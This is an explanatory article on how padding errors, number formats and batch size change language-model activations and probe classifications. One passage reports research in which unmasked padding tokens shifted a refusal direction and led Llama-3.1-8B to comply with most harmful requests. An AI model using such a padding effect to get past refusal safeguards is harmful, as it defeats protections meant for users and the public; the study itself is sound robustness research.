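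Differences of this kind can change a model's answers. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B's scores on 225 multiple-choice questions processed one at a time and in batches of eight with mixed lengths. The scores were bf16 numbers in a range where adjacent values are 0.125 apart. The median change was two of these steps, and the largest was fourteen. Six answers changed with one of the two methods tested and five with the other. Eleven questions run twice in batches of eight got identical scores both times. Because the batch size and the sequence lengths changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

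### Reading or averaging the wrong positions

Many probes read the last token of a text, which in code is often position −1, the last column of the batch. This is correct with left padding, but with right padding the probe reads the activation of a padding token for every text shorter than the longest in the batch.

An index counted from the left can fail when padding is on the left. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a fixed index selected a padding position instead of the final token in Gemma 2, which pads on the left. The error produced a plateau in the results that looked like a property of the model. The paper's final analyses use the mask to find the last real token in all three models it studies.

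Code that uses the mask to find the last token can still select padding if its formula assumes the wrong padding side. In *Different output when we inference through packing with flash attention in bf16*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a script in one reply computes the last token's column as the number of real tokens minus one. This formula is correct for right padding, but the script pads on the left. The shorter text in the thread has 8 real tokens after 14 padding tokens, so the formula gives column 7, which is padding, instead of column 21, which holds the last real token.

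Averages over tokens have a similar problem, because the model also computes activations for padding tokens. The mask keeps real tokens from attending to padding, but it does not remove padding from an average taken afterwards. Kasa and colleagues tested several ways of reading the output while keeping the batch shape fixed. Methods that found the correct token or averaged only over real tokens changed none of 64 labels. Including padding in the average changed 28 of 64 labels in a GPT-2 classifier. Always reading the last column changed 3 of 64 in a BERT classifier, few enough for a researcher to mistake the error for rounding.

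### Rows with nothing to attend to

Under left padding, the first token in a padded row is a padding token, and causal attention lets it attend only to itself. If the mask also blocks padding, every score for this token is −∞ and the softmax computes 0/0, which is NaN.

In the next layer, real tokens give the padding position a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is still NaN, so their activations become NaN too. Using the most negative finite number in the mask, instead of negative infinity, prevents this. All the scores in the padding token's row are then equal, so its attention weights are uniform. The resulting output is meaningless but finite, so a weight of zero removes it from the real tokens' activations.

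### The Gemma 4 report

Some padding errors occur only at certain lengths. *Bug Report*, a post by the user atbolsh on Gemma 4 12B's Hugging Face page, describes one that affects prompts with images. The user took a 282-token prompt with one image, ran it in bf16 with thirteen different amounts of left padding, and compared the next-token logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token) with those of the unpadded prompt.

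At twelve of the thirteen padding lengths, the largest change in any logit was between 0.41 and 0.70. The top logits were about 27, where a bf16 step is 0.125, so these changes were about three to six steps. With seven padding tokens, the largest change was 40.19, and the most likely next token became a special token for audio, although the prompt contained none. Other texts could not have caused this, because the batch held only this prompt. The script took the positions from the mask, and text-only prompts were unaffected at every length tried.

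The user later found that the error occurred whenever the total length, including padding, was one more than a multiple of 32. Seven padding tokens triggered it because 282 + 7 is 289, or 9 × 32 + 1. Padding this prompt by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens would not have triggered it. The error would also be easy to overlook in generated text, where the padded prompt produced a plain list of colored rectangles instead of a full sentence.

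Google replied that it had reproduced the problem and passed it to an internal team. The thread does not include a cause or a fix.

### When the model reads padding as text

Without any mask, the model treats padding as part of the prompt. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) created this error on purpose in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. They tested ten instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, placing 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 128 padding tokens before each prompt and setting the mask to include them as real input.

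The cosine similarity between activations on padded and unpadded versions of 128 prompts, averaged over layers, fell most in the two Llama-2 models and in two Qwen models with 1.8 and 1.5 billion parameters. The Gemma models' activations changed little. Padding also changed each model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space that researchers compute from harmful and harmless prompts. These changes followed much the same pattern across models as the changes in activations, so a researcher who computes a refusal direction without masking the padding may get a different direction from the one the model has in normal use.

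Answer quality dropped sharply in the two Llama-2 models and Qwen-1.8B with four or more padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered normally with up to four padding tokens, gave an empty answer with eight, and produced fragments of words and digits with sixteen. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated more padding. It refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5 percent of them with 128.

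The effect on social bias in Llama-3.1-8B was less regular. As padding increased, bias about age fell, while bias about physical appearance in ambiguous questions rose up to 16 padding tokens and then fell. Himelstein and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary for other reasons, so some of the movement may be noise. The results show how much a missing mask can affect a model, but none of them apply to a batch with a correct mask.

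### A test that separates noise from a bug

To tell rounding from a masking error, a researcher can process one text without padding, then add padding one token at a time, keeping the batch size at one throughout. At each length, the researcher compares the activation of the last real token with its activation in the unpadded run. Rounding usually causes differences of similar size at most lengths and none at some. Missing masks tend to cause differences that grow with the amount of padding, and an error like the one in Gemma 4 causes a jump at particular lengths. Testing 32 consecutive lengths would catch an error that repeats every 32 tokens.

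The next step is to repeat the comparison in a finer format. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide from the developers of a widely used interpretability library, recommends fp64. Rounding differences should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays the same size. fp64 stores 52 mantissa bits, 29 more than fp32, so its steps are 2²⁹ (about 500 million) times smaller. The guide's rule assumes that the first comparison was in fp32. If it was in bf16, the steps shrink by a factor of 2⁴⁵.

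If positions are shifted, a GPT-2 model would fail this test because it receives different input in every number format, while a rotary model would pass because its differences come only from rounding.

The test has practical limits. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB for its weights alone in fp64, so a researcher may be able to run only the first few layers. Some model code converts to fp32 inside RMSNorm or the softmax regardless of the run's format, and the difference may then shrink by much less than eight orders of magnitude. Changing the format can also change which kernels run. FlashAttention works only with 16-bit and smaller formats, so an error in its code would disappear in fp64 and look like rounding noise. The sweep over padding lengths should therefore also use the study's own format and kernels.

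Some common checks are weaker. In *Why do the value of logits change*, another Hugging Face forum thread, a user reports that DistilBERT's logits fail PyTorch's `allclose` test for padded texts but pass for a text without padding. By default, the test allows a relative difference of only about one part in 100,000, so fp32 rounding alone can cause a failure. A second user found that batching copies of the same prompt changed Llama-3-8B's logits in bf16 but not in fp32, which is better evidence of rounding.

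*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) reports that padding changed a reward model's scores by at most 0.0016 on a GPU in fp32. The paper attributes this to rounding because single texts without padding showed the same kind of difference between CPU and GPU. An fp64 run could have shown whether the change came from rounding or a masking error.

TransformerLens also lists the differences its developers normally see between their version of a model and Hugging Face's. "Eager" is the plain PyTorch code for attention, and SDPA is PyTorch's faster built-in function.

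| Format and attention code | Largest absolute difference normally due to rounding |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager | below 5 × 10⁻⁵ (suspicious from 10⁻⁴) |
| fp32, SDPA | below 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bf16, eager | below 10⁻² |

These are one project's working values for comparing two implementations, and they do not transfer directly to padding. The Gemma 4 logits are about 27, where adjacent bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so any nonzero difference between them would exceed the last value in the table. An absolute limit therefore makes sense only for quantities of a known size.

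If a difference turns out to be a bug, the guide recommends comparing the two runs layer by layer, starting with the embeddings. The first point where they differ is the place to look for the cause.

### How much correct padding matters

Khatri's study of probes cannot show how much padding alone changes an activation, because he fixed the length at 128 tokens, so each text had the same amount of padding in every run. His results for different batch sizes suggest what to expect from padding but do not measure its effect.

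Kasa and colleagues varied the padded width, but they recorded labels and class scores, not hidden activations. In one small bf16 test, they changed the width while keeping the positions of the real tokens fixed. This moved the class probabilities of a GPT-2 classifier by up to 4.4 percentage points and changed none of 64 labels. In a similar fp32 test on a GPT-2-sized classifier without position encoding, changing the width moved the logits by at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Neither test shows how often adding padding to the same text would change the classification made by a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model.

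### Packing instead of padding

Packing avoids padding by joining several texts into one long row. The position indices restart at zero for each text, and the attention code uses them to find the boundaries, so tokens attend only to tokens in the same text. *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention* (2024) compares several forms of packing against padding for training. Packing also works for extracting activations.

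Packing saves the most time when the texts differ in length. *FuTransformer* (2026) gives the example of a batch with one text of 2,048 tokens and seven of 128. Padding them to equal length makes 16,384 tokens, of which only 2,944 are real, and packing was 5.07 times faster. When all the texts had the same length, packing made no visible difference to speed.

Packing does not remove rounding differences. The Hugging Face user who started the thread on packing ran two texts through Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, once padded (two rows of 22 tokens) and once packed (one row of 30). The user reports that the outputs were the same in fp16 but slightly different in bf16. The first coordinate of the first token was 2.4062 with padding and 2.5312 with packing, a difference of eight bf16 steps.

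Packing can also go wrong if the attention code misses a boundary and lets tokens in the second text attend to the first. This error can't affect the first text in the row, because tokens never attend to later ones. If only the later texts differ substantially from a padded run, the boundaries are probably the cause. In the values the user printed, the largest difference was about 0.16 in the first text and 0.12 in the second, so there is no sign of this error. The row's total length, and therefore the shape of every matrix product, still depends on which texts share the row.

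## How large the differences are and how they travel through the layers

Khatri measured most directly how far activations move, keeping the padded length fixed while varying the batch size and the number format. He ran three open models: the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and the post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The texts were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, 5,159 text messages and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

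Khatri ran each model on every text at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16, for a total of 81 runs. After the prompt, the model generated 20 tokens, using the most likely token at each step. Khatri saved the residual stream at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. At each position, he saved it after block 3, after the blocks halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and after the last block. Differences between runs at the last prompt token come only from the arithmetic, while those at later positions can also come from differences in the generated text.

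He also trained probes to classify the film reviews by sentiment and the text messages as spam or not. The TruthfulQA questions had no labels in his setup, so he used them only to compare activations. The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. He trained each probe at batch size 4 on one model, dataset, format, layer and position, then tested it at every available batch size and format. This gave 864 probes, and he kept 768 after discarding Gemma's fp16 runs.

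Khatri ran most of the experiments on an NVIDIA L4, but he ran the two 8B models, Llama and Qwen, on an A100 in fp32 because their weights did not fit into the L4's memory. His comparisons between fp32 and 16-bit formats for these two models therefore change the GPU as well as the format. Each comparison between batch sizes used a single GPU, as did each comparison between bf16 and fp16 and each one for Gemma.

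### Differences at the last prompt token

The table gives medians over texts, layers and datasets. The fourth column converts Khatri's counts of fp32 steps into steps of the lower-precision format in each comparison.

| What changes | Model | Median relative L2 distance | Median change in a coordinate | Same GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size in fp32 | Llama, Qwen | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Batch size in fp32 | Gemma | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 33 fp32 steps | yes |
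| Batch size in fp16 | Llama | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 3 fp16 steps | yes |
| Batch size in fp16 | Qwen | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3 fp16 steps | yes |
| Batch size in bf16 | Llama | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 3 bf16 steps | yes |
| Batch size in bf16 | Qwen | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3 bf16 steps | yes |
| Batch size in bf16 | Gemma | 4.9 × 10⁻³ | 4 bf16 steps | yes |
| fp32 to fp16 | Llama | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 fp16 steps | no |
| fp32 to fp16 | Qwen | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 fp16 steps | no |
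| fp32 to bf16 | Llama | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.1 bf16 steps | no |
| fp32 to bf16 | Qwen | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 bf16 steps | no |
| fp32 to bf16 | Gemma | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 bf16 steps | yes |

In bf16, changing the batch size typically moves an activation by 0.5 to 1.3 percent of its length. In fp16, the same change moves Llama's and Qwen's activations about one eighth as far. The median coordinate moves by three rounding steps in both formats, but a bf16 step is eight times as wide as an fp16 step. The differences therefore scale with the step size, as expected if they are rounding noise.

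Results from Zhu and colleagues roughly confirm the factor of eight. They measured the mean squared error of the final activation, after normalization, against an fp32 reference. Across five models, the error was 23 to 54 times as large in bf16 as in fp16. Taking square roots to convert squared errors to distances gives a factor of about 5 to 7.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) independently measured the batch effect in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. With the format unchanged, they found a relative distance of 1.27 × 10⁻² between batch sizes 1 and 8, close to Khatri's bf16 result for Llama. They also compared bf16 with fp16 at a fixed batch size. The distance was 1.05 × 10⁻² for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 2.19 × 10⁻² for Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect varies by at least a factor of two between models.

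Khatri found no rare large differences hidden by the median at block 3, the earliest layer he recorded. When he changed the batch size in bf16, 24 activations (0.04 percent) did not change, and every other distance was between about 0.1 and 3 percent. The length of a text and the norm (magnitude) of its activation together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in distance. However, no text was longer than 128 tokens, and no batch was larger than 16, which is small for a production server.

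### Why a new batch size can matter more than a new format

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations slightly further than switching from fp32 to bf16 at the same batch size (4.9 × 10⁻³ against 4.4 × 10⁻³), even though the switch removes 16 mantissa bits and a new batch size removes none. This is because an fp32 activation has almost no rounding error, so its distance from a bf16 activation reflects the error of one run, while the distance between two bf16 activations reflects the errors of both.

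Suppose the two bf16 runs differ from the fp32 activation by the error vectors e₁ and e₂. The squared distance between the runs is then

‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² − 2 e₁·e₂

If the errors were independent, they would be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the last term would be close to zero. With two errors of 4.4 × 10⁻³, the distance would then be √2 × 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 6.2 × 10⁻³. If both runs had the same errors, the distance would be zero. The measured distance of 4.9 × 10⁻³ is between these two values, so the runs seem to share part of their error.

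Solving the equation for e₁·e₂ gives a correlation of about 0.38 between the errors. Each error would then consist of a shared part of about 2.7 × 10⁻³ and a part of about 3.5 × 10⁻³ that changes with the batch. This calculation is rough because the formula holds for individual activations, while the inputs are medians over many activations. Some shared error is plausible because changing the order of summation often leaves a kernel's rounded result, and therefore its rounding error, unchanged. If the estimate is right, averaging activations over several batch sizes would reduce the part that changes but leave the shared part.

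Khatri treats the Gemma result as evidence about Gemma alone, because the gap is only 11 percent. The order is the same for Llama and Qwen, but their fp32 runs used a different GPU.

### No drift with batch size

If a larger batch pushes activations steadily in one direction, the distance from batch size 4 to 16 should be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. If each batch size instead adds its own random error, all three distances should be about equal. For example, if the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16 are each 1 percent, the distance from 4 to 16 should be 2 percent with steady drift and about 1 percent with random errors.

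Khatri tested this for every combination of model, dataset, layer, position and 16-bit format, and equal distances were the better prediction in all 224 cases. At the last prompt token, this prediction was typically off by 1.5 percent and the drift prediction by 50 percent. No two of the three batch sizes can have given the same activations throughout. If 8 and 16 had, for example, the distance between them would have been zero, and the drift prediction would have been better.

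The test compares the three batch sizes only with each other, so it can't detect an error that all three share, such as the one estimated for Gemma.

### Similarity across many texts

The relative L2 distance compares two activations of the same text. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations, and so shows whether the texts keep their arrangement relative to each other. Let H and H′ be the activations from two runs, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and subtract from each column its mean. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give the formula

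CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 only if one set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, possibly with all coordinates multiplied by the same number.

At the last prompt token, CKA was at least 0.995 in every comparison Khatri made, so rounding barely changes the overall arrangement of the activations. Rotating activations doesn't change their CKA, so a probe trained on one set could fail completely on a rotated copy even though the CKA between them is 1. Here, the small relative distances rule out a large rotation.

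Nearest-neighbor overlap is more sensitive to small changes. For each text, Khatri listed the ten texts with the closest activations in each run, then divided the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share nine texts, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. After a change of batch size, the average overlap was 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16, and the lowest value was 0.70. The average would be 0.95 if about one text in four had a single neighbor replaced and the rest had none replaced. Texts at almost the same distance can easily swap places, which matters for methods that use neighbors directly.

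The noise tends to be larger in directions along which the texts differ more. Khatri ranked the 50 directions along which the activations varied most, once by how much the texts differed and once by how much noise there was. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.88. This fits rounding, which causes larger errors in larger numbers. Restricting a probe to the directions with the most variation therefore doesn't remove the noise. Whether the noise changes the probe's classifications depends on how far apart the classes are.

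### Does the noise grow with depth?

A transformer rounds its activations many times on the way from the first block to the last, so the differences could grow at every step. Khatri measured this by comparing the relative L2 distances d₁ and d₂ at two recorded blocks ℓ₁ and ℓ₂:

growth per block = (d₂ / d₁)^(1 / (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

The median growth in noise was 1 percent per block, which compounds to a factor of about 1.33 over the 29 blocks from block 3 to the end of Llama. Deeper blocks were typically 1.6 times as noisy as block 3, with a range from 1.1 to 6.4.

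Zhu and colleagues instead report that bf16 noise grows exponentially with depth. They ran Qwen3-14B on medical exam questions in both bf16 and fp32, and fed the bf16 run the tokens that the fp32 run had generated so that the text was identical. They then computed the mean squared error (MSE) between the two runs' residual streams after every layer.

Both findings can be true, because Khatri divides the difference by the norm of the activation and MSE does not. For an activation a with n coordinates,

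MSE = (relative L2 distance)² × ‖a‖² / n

If the norm grows tenfold and the relative distance stays at 1 percent, the MSE grows a hundredfold.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument that the norm should grow. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm after L layers is L, so the norm is about √L. A later layer then has to add a vector of about that length to have much effect on the stream, so the updates grow as well. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that updates tend to point partly in the same direction as the stream, since each layer takes the stream as its input, and this makes the norm grow faster. In the paper's tests, ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times as large as those of models designed to avoid this effect.

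The differences may not grow evenly from layer to layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the angle between a layer's update and the residual stream changes markedly around the middle of the network.

Du and colleagues measured the absolute and relative distances between bf16 and fp16 activations in the same TinyLlama runs, at the first generated token and averaged over 50 math problems. Between the first and last of the 22 layers, the absolute L2 distance rose from 0.0021 to 0.934, a factor of about 445. The relative distance started at 0.39 percent and stayed below 1.3 percent at every layer, so it rose by a factor of at most 3.3. The activation norm must therefore have grown by a factor of at least about 130, which accounts for most of the increase in absolute distance.

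Du and colleagues describe the absolute distance as growing roughly linearly with depth. The MSE, which is proportional to the square of that distance, would then roughly quadruple whenever the depth doubles. A steeply rising MSE curve is therefore not enough to show that each layer multiplies the error it receives.

Growing norms may also explain the curve for Qwen3-14B. This is a conjecture, but another result from Zhu and colleagues supports it. They estimated how much each layer contributes to the final error and found that the first layers contribute little. If the network amplified errors at every layer, early errors should matter most because they pass through the most layers. Small early contributions fit better with later layers adding larger errors because they handle larger numbers. The estimation method assumes that the error a layer adds depends mainly on the activations and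 hardly on errors from earlier layers.

The relative distance can stay almost flat if the norm of the residual stream grows through the layers, as a rough estimate shows. Rounding a vector to bf16 once changes it by about 0.15 percent of its length, if the mantissas are evenly spread. Each block adds its attention and feed-forward updates to the stream separately, so a stream kept in bf16 is rounded twice per block, or 6 times by block 3 and 64 times by the end of Llama. With independent errors and a constant norm, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of roundings, from 0.37 percent at block 3 to 1.2 percent at the end, a factor of 3.3. This is well above the typical growth Khatri found. If the norm grows tenfold along the way, however, an early error counts only a tenth as much at the end, and the relative distance grows more slowly. The estimate leaves out rounding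 errors inside the updates.

### A few very large activations

Dividing by the norm causes a different problem when a few coordinates have values much larger than the rest, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that early layers write these values into a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first, and that these positions then attract much of the model's attention.

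Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1 or −1. Its norm is about 1,002, while the 4,095 small coordinates alone have a norm of about 64. If noise changes every small coordinate by 1 percent and leaves the large one unchanged, the relative L2 distance is about 0.064 percent. For a probe that reads only the small coordinates, the relative noise is 1 percent, about sixteen times as much.

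The large coordinate can also make the noise look bigger than it is for most coordinates. Between 512 and 1,024, neighboring bf16 values are 4 apart. Moving the large coordinate by one step gives a relative distance of 0.4 percent, six times as much as changing all the other coordinates by 1 percent.

If the large coordinates make up a share w of the squared norm and have no error, the relative distance over the remaining coordinates is 1/√(1 − w) times the relative distance over all coordinates. Delisle and Tan derive the same relation for squared errors. In their models w can be very large, because a single direction holds between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle-layer activations. A sparse autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

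How much this affects a study depends on the model and on which tokens the researcher reads. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Khatri read the last prompt token, so this probably has little effect on his distances for Llama. The Qwen-2.5 result may not hold for Qwen3-8B.

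In Khatri's Gemma results, the median coordinate moved by four bf16 steps, or between 1.6 and 3.1 percent of its value, but the whole activation moved by only 0.49 percent of its length. This is probably because a few large coordinates, whose relative changes are small, dominate the norm of Gemma's activations. The two figures are much closer for Llama, whose median coordinate moved by three steps, or between 1.2 and 2.3 percent, and whose whole activation moved by 1.3 percent.

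The CKA values also suggest that Gemma's relative distance is small partly because its activations have a large norm. When the batch size changed in bf16, Gemma had the smallest relative distance of the three models but also the lowest median CKA, 0.9988 against 0.9999 for the other two. A large coordinate with nearly the same value for every text would increase the norm and so reduce the relative distance, but CKA removes it by subtracting each coordinate's mean. Confirming this explanation would require examining the individual coordinates. Until that is done, Gemma's smaller relative distance is weak evidence that it is less sensitive to batch size.

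Large activations that vary between texts or layers can distort CKA too. Gahtan and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens of a text and used CKA to measure how similar a model's layers are to each other. They combined these similarities into a single number and compared it with a reference value. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the norm at the first token spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2, the number was 24 percent below the reference with the first token included and 41 percent below without it. In Gemma-3-12B, the number was about 17 percent above the reference at first, but at least 27 percent below it in every variant that reduced the influence of the spikes.

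### When fp16 cannot hold the values

Khatri had to discard Gemma's fp16 runs because some activations exceeded the format's limit. He had saved four activation vectors and the logits at each token position. The activation after block 3 was finite, but the other three and the logits were NaN for every text, batch size and position.

A single infinite coordinate makes the root mean square in RMSNorm infinite. Dividing by it turns the finite coordinates into zero and the infinite one into NaN, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined. The next matrix product spreads the NaN to every coordinate.

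Other users had already reported Gemma's overflow problem and traced it to how the model scales its token embeddings, combined with large weights in some of its normalization steps. Only certain models have this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, and found no value above 1,024, about a sixty-fourth of the fp16 limit. For other models, they suggest rescaling the few coordinates that could overflow.

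Overflow is a separate problem from rounding noise because it occurs when values exceed the range of the number format. A researcher can measure rounding noise and compare it with the effect under study, but can't compute a meaningful distance from a vector of NaNs. Changing the batch size or summing order would not bring the values back into range.

Khatri also discarded the finite activations after block 3 at the generated tokens, because the model had chosen those tokens from logits that were all NaN and the text was meaningless. A researcher who saved only an early layer would have seen ordinary numbers and might not have noticed the problem.

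## Rounding noise compared with the signal a probe reads

In bf16, changing the batch size typically moves an activation by about 1 percent of its length. A probe reduces the activation to a single score and compares it with a threshold. Whether the probe's classification changes depends on how far rounding noise moves the score and how close the score was to the threshold.

### From a noisy activation to a changed verdict

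A linear probe computes the score

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The verdict is positive if s is above zero. Khatri's probes first rescale each coordinate using its mean and spread in the training data, but w and b can absorb this step. If rounding adds a vector d to the activation, the score becomes

w·(x + d) + b = s + w·d

The verdict flips only if w·d has the opposite sign to s and a larger magnitude. If noise lowers every score by 0.1, the verdict changes for a text with a score of 0.05 but not for one with a score of 3.

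The texts that flip in this case are those with scores between 0 and 0.1. Their share is about 0.1 times the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of texts per unit of score. If noise raises every score by 0.1, the texts between −0.1 and 0 flip instead. Averaging over noise of both signs and all sizes gives

flip rate ≈ (density of scores at the threshold) × (mean size of w·d)

The formula assumes that the density hardly changes over the range of the noise, and that texts near the threshold receive the same noise as other texts. It also works for small neural-network probes if w is the gradient of the score at x.

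Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the same relation for a model's choice of next token, but with an extra factor of 1/2. The factor appears because the margin there is the top token's lead over the runner-up, which is never negative, so only a shift in one direction can change the choice. A probe's score can lie on either side of its threshold, so the relation for probes doesn't include the factor.

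If the noise in a single text's score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a score at distance m from the threshold flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50 percent at the threshold, 16 percent one σ away, 2.3 percent at two σ and 0.1 percent at three. Averaging it over texts spread evenly around the threshold gives the flip rate above.

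Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score answers. Their noise came from quantization, here storing the weights in 4 bits, and was much larger than the noise from changing the batch size. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89 and 100 percent of the flips were within two σ of the threshold. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30, typically by 20 to 45 percent. For some language models that compare two answers directly, it predicted too few. In one case it predicted that 23.6 percent would flip, and 37.6 percent did. The formula is therefore better at showing which examples are fragile than at predicting how many will flip.

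The same pattern appears in speaker verification, where a model scores whether two recordings come from the same person and the score is compared with a fixed threshold. In *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026), storing one model's weights in 2 bits wrongly reversed 22 percent of results when the score was within 0.01 of the threshold, and about 0.006 percent when it was more than 0.1 away.

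### How much of the noise reaches the score

Suppose an activation has length 100, and the noise d and the vector w each have length 1, so that w·d is the part of the noise along w. If the noise points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its squared length is on average spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions. The part along w is then typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the noise's length. The root-mean-square change in the score is 0.0156, and the average size of the change is 0.0125.

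Suppose that the scores of positive texts average 4 and those of negative texts average −4, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, and that the two classes are the same size. The probe is right 97.7 percent of the time, and the density at the threshold is 0.027 per unit of score. The flip rate is 0.027 × 0.0125, or 0.034 percent, about one text in 3,000. If all the noise pointed along w, the score would move by 1 and about 3 percent of the classifications would flip.

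Khatri compared the 50 main directions and found that real rounding noise tends to be larger in those where the texts differ more. This matters because a probe often reads a direction in which texts differ strongly.

If the noise in every direction is a fixed fraction c of the spread between texts, the noise in the score is c times the spread of the scores, whatever w is. If texts typically lie 50 units from their average activation, noise of length 1 makes c equal to 2 percent. The scores in the example have an overall standard deviation of about 4.5, including the gap between the classes. The noise in the score would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.089 and a mean size of 0.071, and the flip rate would be 0.19 percent, nearly six times the rate for random directions.

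These inputs are invented, and Khatri's result is a correlation between rankings, which does not show that noise and spread are proportional. But the example shows why dividing by 64 can make a probe look safer than it is. A researcher can avoid both assumptions by measuring w·d directly as the difference between the probe's scores in two runs.

### What changed at the last prompt token

Khatri trained 768 probes, 192 of which read the last prompt token. Testing these 192 at other batch sizes and in other formats gave 1,392 transfers, each comparing a probe's accuracy in the new configuration with its accuracy in the one it was trained on.

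Accuracy was the same in 74 percent of the transfers and changed by 0.04 percentage points on average. The largest change was 0.47 points, a net change of five sentences in the test set of 1,066 film reviews. Accuracy fell in 178 transfers and rose in 187, so there is no sign that probes generally get worse in a new configuration.

Khatri also took probes trained on fp32 activations from the last block, applied each one to the activations from two runs, and counted the test texts on which its verdicts differed. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

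| What differs between the runs | Verdicts compared | Verdicts that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size in fp32 | 50,490 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch size in fp16 | 33,660 | about 6 | 0.018% |
| Batch size in bf16 | 50,490 | about 72 | 0.143% |
| fp32 against fp16 | 100,980 | about 12 | 0.012% |
| fp32 against bf16 | 151,470 | about 177 | 0.117% |
| bf16 against fp16 | 100,980 | about 103 | 0.102% |
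| All comparisons | 488,070 | about 370 | 0.076% |

Overall, about one verdict in 1,300 changed. There were 370 flips across 522 comparisons, or less than one per comparison on average. Each comparison runs one probe on the 1,066 or 804 test texts of one dataset. Because the comparisons reuse the same texts, a few texts near the threshold may account for many of the flips, so the results are less precise than half a million independent verdicts would be.

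Changing the batch size flips probe verdicts eight times as often in bf16 as in fp16. It also moves activations about eight times as far in bf16, so the formula predicts this ratio if the density at the threshold is the same in both formats. The match may be partly luck, because the fp16 rate is based on about six flips and excludes Gemma.

We learn little about the Llama and Qwen probes from the absence of flips in fp32, because almost all of these models' activations were identical bit for bit. Gemma's activations differed, but only by about a ten-thousandth of the bf16 distance. At that noise level, the formula predicts far less than one flip in Gemma's 16,830 comparisons. Khatri also found no flips at the generated tokens, which brings the total to 201,960 fp32 verdicts without a flip.

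Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found the same stability in a different kind of model, a 421-million-parameter encoder that picks one of several named options. In fp32, none of its 2,294 decisions changed when they ran it at batch sizes of 1, 4 and 64 instead of 16, or reversed the order of the texts. All runs used the same GPU and software.

### Why accuracy hides flips

Accuracy counts how many verdicts are right, so two flips in opposite directions leave it unchanged. Suppose a spam probe reads 1,000 messages in two runs:

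| Messages | Flagged in both runs | Flagged only in run A | Flagged only in run B | Flagged in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 spam | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 900 normal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 885 |

Each run correctly classifies 85 spam messages and 890 normal ones, so both have an accuracy of 97.5 percent. But the two runs classify 20 messages differently. Per-example agreement, the share of messages given the same label in both runs, is therefore 98 percent, and the flip rate is 2 percent.

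Most of that agreement comes from normal messages that neither run flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two runs would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two runs flagged messages independently at their own rates. Both runs flag 9.5 percent of the messages, so pₑ is 0.095² + 0.905², or 0.828. This makes κ about 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The lower figure fits what an operator would notice, since about one in ten of the messages flagged in run A is not flagged in run B.

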